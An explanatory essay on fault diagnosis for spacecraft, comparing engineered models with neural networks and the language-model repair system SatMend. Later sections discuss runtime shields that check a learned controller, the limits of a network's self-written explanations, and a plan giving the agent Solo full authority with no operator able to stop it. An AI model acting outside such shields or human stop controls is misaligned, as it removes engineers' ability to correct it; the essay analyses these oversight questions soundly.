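Learned models are most attractive where engineers have left something out of their own models. A model limited to hardware would have omitted both Mars Polar Lander's stored touchdown signal and Spirit's file system. A network trained on telemetry could in principle learn a relationship between two readings that no engineer had thought of, including one that passes through software. It could also spare each mission the work of writing a new model, work that limited what Livingstone 2 could cover on EO-1.

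NASA's Lunar Trailblazer, which launched on the same rocket as Odin, is a recent example of what engineers can miss. Moon Monday's *NASA falters in communications yet again with Lunar Trailblazer failure* reports that the spacecraft's solar panels pointed directly away from the Sun, and that problems in onboard fault-management software kept the computer from correcting the error. According to Michigan Public (2026), a NASA panel found that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had not properly tested the pointing software. Other software faults then made the error difficult, and eventually impossible, to fix from the ground.

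This was a failure of conventional fault protection, and a model-based program might also have caught it. The readings would have violated a simple constraint that panels facing the Sun must produce current. Solo sits above the control code, so if that code had the direction reversed, an instruction from Solo to face the Sun would have turned the panels away again. To recover, Solo would have had to infer the reversal and command the opposite direction, or bypass the code.

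A network can detect an anomaly more easily than it can isolate the fault behind it. One established detection method trains the network to predict the next reading from earlier ones and raises an alarm when the error is large. *SatMend* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hundman and colleagues that applied this method to real spacecraft telemetry, with thresholds that adapt to the data. In the ASTERIA example, the tachometer and the gyroscopes implied different speeds for a wheel. A network trained only on healthy data could flag the mismatch as abnormal, but to tell a bad tachometer from a bad wheel it would need more information, such as labelled examples of both faults. MONSID could use its equations to tell them apart without prior examples of either fault.

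### Where the examples come from

Labelled examples of real faults are scarce. Even the safe-mode records that Pujari and colleagues used come from spacecraft with different hardware, sensors and software. Odin returned very little data before AstroForge lost contact with it, so the company can have hardly any deep-space telemetry of its own.

Simulation can supply as many examples as anyone wants. AstroForge already runs its flight software against simulated wheels, sensors and physics, and Gialich notes that this lets engineers try battery failures that would be dangerous on real hardware. A network could train on thousands of such runs. But engineers wrote the simulator and chose which failures to simulate, so any leak path they left out will also be missing from the training data. Training on simulations therefore moves much of the engineering into the simulator, where an omission may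 be harder to notice than in a list of modes.

The difference is clearest when conditions change. Suppose DeepSpace-2 moved to a point 20 million kilometres farther from the Sun than Earth is. Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance, so its panels would receive about 22 per cent less. An engineered model that includes this law predicts the drop without any examples. A network trained only on data from near Earth might wrongly report a failing panel, or it might handle the change correctly; its training doesn't determine which. Engineers could remove this particular problem by adding training runs at different distances, but only if they anticipated it.

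Engineered models also fail in conditions their authors did not anticipate, as happened with the mistaken magnetic field on ASTERIA, but they allow an explicit "unknown" mode. A network that chooses among the faults in its training data may assign a high probability to one of them even when none is right, as s-FEAST could when the real fault was missing from its list.

### Reasons that an engineer can check

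PiLogic's program, which NASA selected in August 2026, is a current example of the engineered alternative to learned models. It assigns probabilities to possible faults.

Suppose a wheel slows down and an instrument gets cold. Each has a 0.01 probability of failing by itself. The power supply they share has a 0.001 probability of failing, and its failure would cause both symptoms.

| Explanation | Prior probability | After both symptoms | After a slow wheel only |
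|---|---|---|---|
| Supply failed | 0.001 | 91% | 0% |
| Wheel and instrument failed separately | about 0.0001 | 9% | 0% |
| Only the wheel failed | about 0.01 | 0% | 100% |

An engineer who doubts the 91 per cent can trace it to three numbers and one assumption about the supply. If the supply turns out to be less reliable than expected, the engineer only has to change one number. The calculation doesn't require any recorded supply failures, but someone has to know that the two devices share a supply and provide the three numbers, which are often guesses.

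A neural network does not provide a comparable list of reasons. One that can produce language can write an explanation, but that text is another output of the network and may not describe the calculation behind the decision. The lack of a reliable explanation matters less while Autonomy-1 is flying, when nobody will be there to approve the decision, than afterwards, when engineers have to work out whether a success was luck.

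Verification differs for the same reason. Engineers can check a valve's rules separately from the rest of the model, as they did for Livingstone and MONSID. Changing one of a network's internal numbers may affect its response to many faults at once, so engineers mostly have to test the whole network. With 2,500 inputs, even two possible values each would give about 10⁷⁵² combinations. Livingstone's state spaces were also enormous, but model checkers could handle them by exploiting logical rules that a trained network does not have.

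### Engineered checks around a network

Several research groups combine learned and engineered methods. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, argues that engineers can certify rule-based software, but that it handles unexpected situations poorly. Because a trained network can do more but is hard to verify, Shojaei proposes running a learned controller inside a runtime shield, a smaller program that engineers can verify. Pavone, in *AI-based autonomy for aerospace systems*, also expects learning to supplement model-based control rather than replace it. In one example, a transformer generates an initial guess for a spacecraft's rendezvous trajectory, and a conventional optimizer computes the trajectory from there, so a poor guess mainly adds computing time.

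Parts of this approach have been tested in space. Advanced Space reports that a neural network on the lunar probe CAPSTONE designed a manoeuvre, which a separate onboard program then checked. The first attempt had failed because of a wrong file path, and the company counts that failure as an unplanned test of the error handling. The US Air Force Research Laboratory went further, and reports that a neural network uploaded to a small satellite controlled the satellite's orientation within a single orbit, without human intervention. Both experiments concerned control, and neither required the network to diagnose a fault.

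A shield can reject a command that would point the camera at the Sun or drain the battery. It works best when there is a safe alternative, such as holding the current attitude and waiting. During a braking burn with a failed engine, the spacecraft still needs thrust, so a shield that rejects the network's proposal would need its own way of choosing a repair. In the cases that most need onboard recovery, the engineered shield would therefore have to be nearly as capable as the learned network it supervises.

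### SatMend: repairing software between contacts

SatMend applies large language models to the kind of fault that stopped Spirit, a failure in software. It maintains programs on a group of satellites that have only intermittent contact with the ground. The language models run on Earth, so SatMend does not remove the need for contact. It tries to make better use of each window:

1. The ground system receives alarms, source code, a description of what each program should do, and a map of which programs depend on which.
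2. Language-model agents decide whether a program needs new code or only a restart or a restored configuration. They keep what they have learned from one version of a program while they work on the next.
3. Ordinary tests check each repair for the exact version concerned.
4. The ground sends a repair as soon as it passes, while the agents continue with the others.
5. A separate program on each satellite installs the repair and checks that the application works again.

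One satellite serves as the gateway to the rest. If its message-forwarding program fails, the others become unreachable, so the installer runs independently of that program and can repair the gateway first. Once a repair has reached the gateway, the gateway can continue delivering it to the other satellites after contact with Earth ends.

Luo and colleagues tested this in simulation, using public components of F Prime, a flight software framework from JPL. Across six configurations with 16 to 64 satellites, they counted how many of 224 faulty applications each method restored within 600 seconds:

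| Method | Restored | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SatMend | 192 | 86% |
| RepairAgent | 124 | 55% |
| SWE-Search | 115 | 51% |
| Agentless | 77 | 34% |
| SWE-agent | 40 | 18% |

The other methods in the table are general program-repair tools that were not designed for contact windows, so part of SatMend's lead comes from scheduling. The result still shows that language models can produce working repairs without an engineer listing each one in advance. It is little evidence that they could handle a failing valve, which has no source code to read and cannot be replaced by an upload.

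SatMend also relies on engineered knowledge at almost every step. It uses the dependency map to recognize when a healthy program has raised an alarm only because another program has stopped. Livingstone 2 distinguished a dead power supply from a motionless cover in the same way. Repairs must pass the tests before they are sent to the satellite, but if the tests omit a requirement, a bad repair can pass on the ground and again on the satellite.

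These systems differ most in what happens to their output:

| System | Evidence so far | Acts or advises? |
|---|---|---|
| SatMend | Simulation | Acts: software delivers repairs that pass the tests |
| AFRL's attitude network | Flight | Acts: it controlled the satellite's orientation |
| CAPSTONE's manoeuvre network | Flight | Proposes a manoeuvre for a separate onboard check |
| Solo on DeepSpace-2 | Not yet flown | Advises: nothing carries out its decisions |
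| Solo on Autonomy-1 | Not yet flown | Acts: no commands from Earth |

Luo and colleagues also describe a more cautious design by Campanelli and Hiebl, in which a language model can search documents, analyse telemetry and prepare commands for a simulated satellite, but an operator has to confirm each command.

### What a trial without control authority can show

On DeepSpace-2, conventional software will protect the probe. Either of two simple, radiation-hardened controllers can restart a faulty flight computer or switch to the spare, and the probe can fall back on a safe mode or a minimum-power mode. Solo can therefore make mistakes without harming the probe, as long as it does not take processor time or memory from essential programs.

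Such a trial is a good test of diagnosis because whether a wheel has failed does not depend on which program is in charge. Engineers can compare Solo's conclusions with what they later find to be true, count false alarms, as the EO-1 team did, and measure whether Solo keeps up with real sensors on a real flight computer. They can also look for proposals that would have broken a flight rule.

The number of faults on DeepSpace-2 will limit what AstroForge can learn about Solo. The spacecraft in Pujari and colleagues' database entered safe mode about eleven times each, on average. Suppose DeepSpace-2 had eleven serious faults and Solo diagnosed all of them correctly. A program that was right only 76 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of doing the same (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05), and a higher chance if there were fewer faults.

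Solo's proposed commands are harder to evaluate, because telemetry shows the effects only of commands that the spacecraft carried out. Suppose the battery is draining and Solo proposes turning the spacecraft towards the Sun, but the conventional flight software switches off a computer instead and the battery recovers. The telemetry doesn't show whether the turn would have charged the battery sooner or blinded a star tracker and started a tumble. A good outcome therefore doesn't show that Solo was wrong when it disagreed with the flight software, and when the two agree, the outcome supports only that one step.

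The gap widens with each step, because Solo's next proposal will respond to the situation that the conventional software has created rather than the one that Solo's own commands would have led to. Even a program that matched the operators in 99 per cent of its decisions would have a 63 per cent chance of departing from them at least once in 100 decisions, if its departures were independent. After that first departure, it would be in a situation that the trial had not covered. Solo also cannot try out active diagnosis, such as a short thruster pulse to tell two faults apart, because nobody will fire the thruster.

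Engineers can recreate a recorded situation in a simulator and run Solo's command. This could expose many bad decisions before Autonomy-1 flies, but the result depends on the simulator's accuracy. If Solo was trained on the same simulator, a mistake in how it simulates the hardware would affect both the training and the test.

AstroForge plans to give Solo no authority on DeepSpace-2 and full authority on Autonomy-1. Solo would also move from a cruise between planets to an orbit around the Earth, where heating, sunlight and communications follow a different pattern. A more gradual plan would let Solo issue a few commands at a time, starting with those that are easy to reverse and are sent when a mistake would not need immediate correction. Engineers could also inject faults while Solo had control, as they did with the Remote Agent.

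Autonomy-1 could provide the evidence that the trial cannot, but only if something breaks. A flight without faults would show that Solo can run routine operations and leave healthy equipment alone, which a stored sequence of commands might also have managed. If Solo responds badly to a fault, the plan gives no operator a role in stopping it, whereas operators could stop the agent on Deep Space 1 with one command. The conventional software underneath Solo would have to recognize and refuse the bad command.
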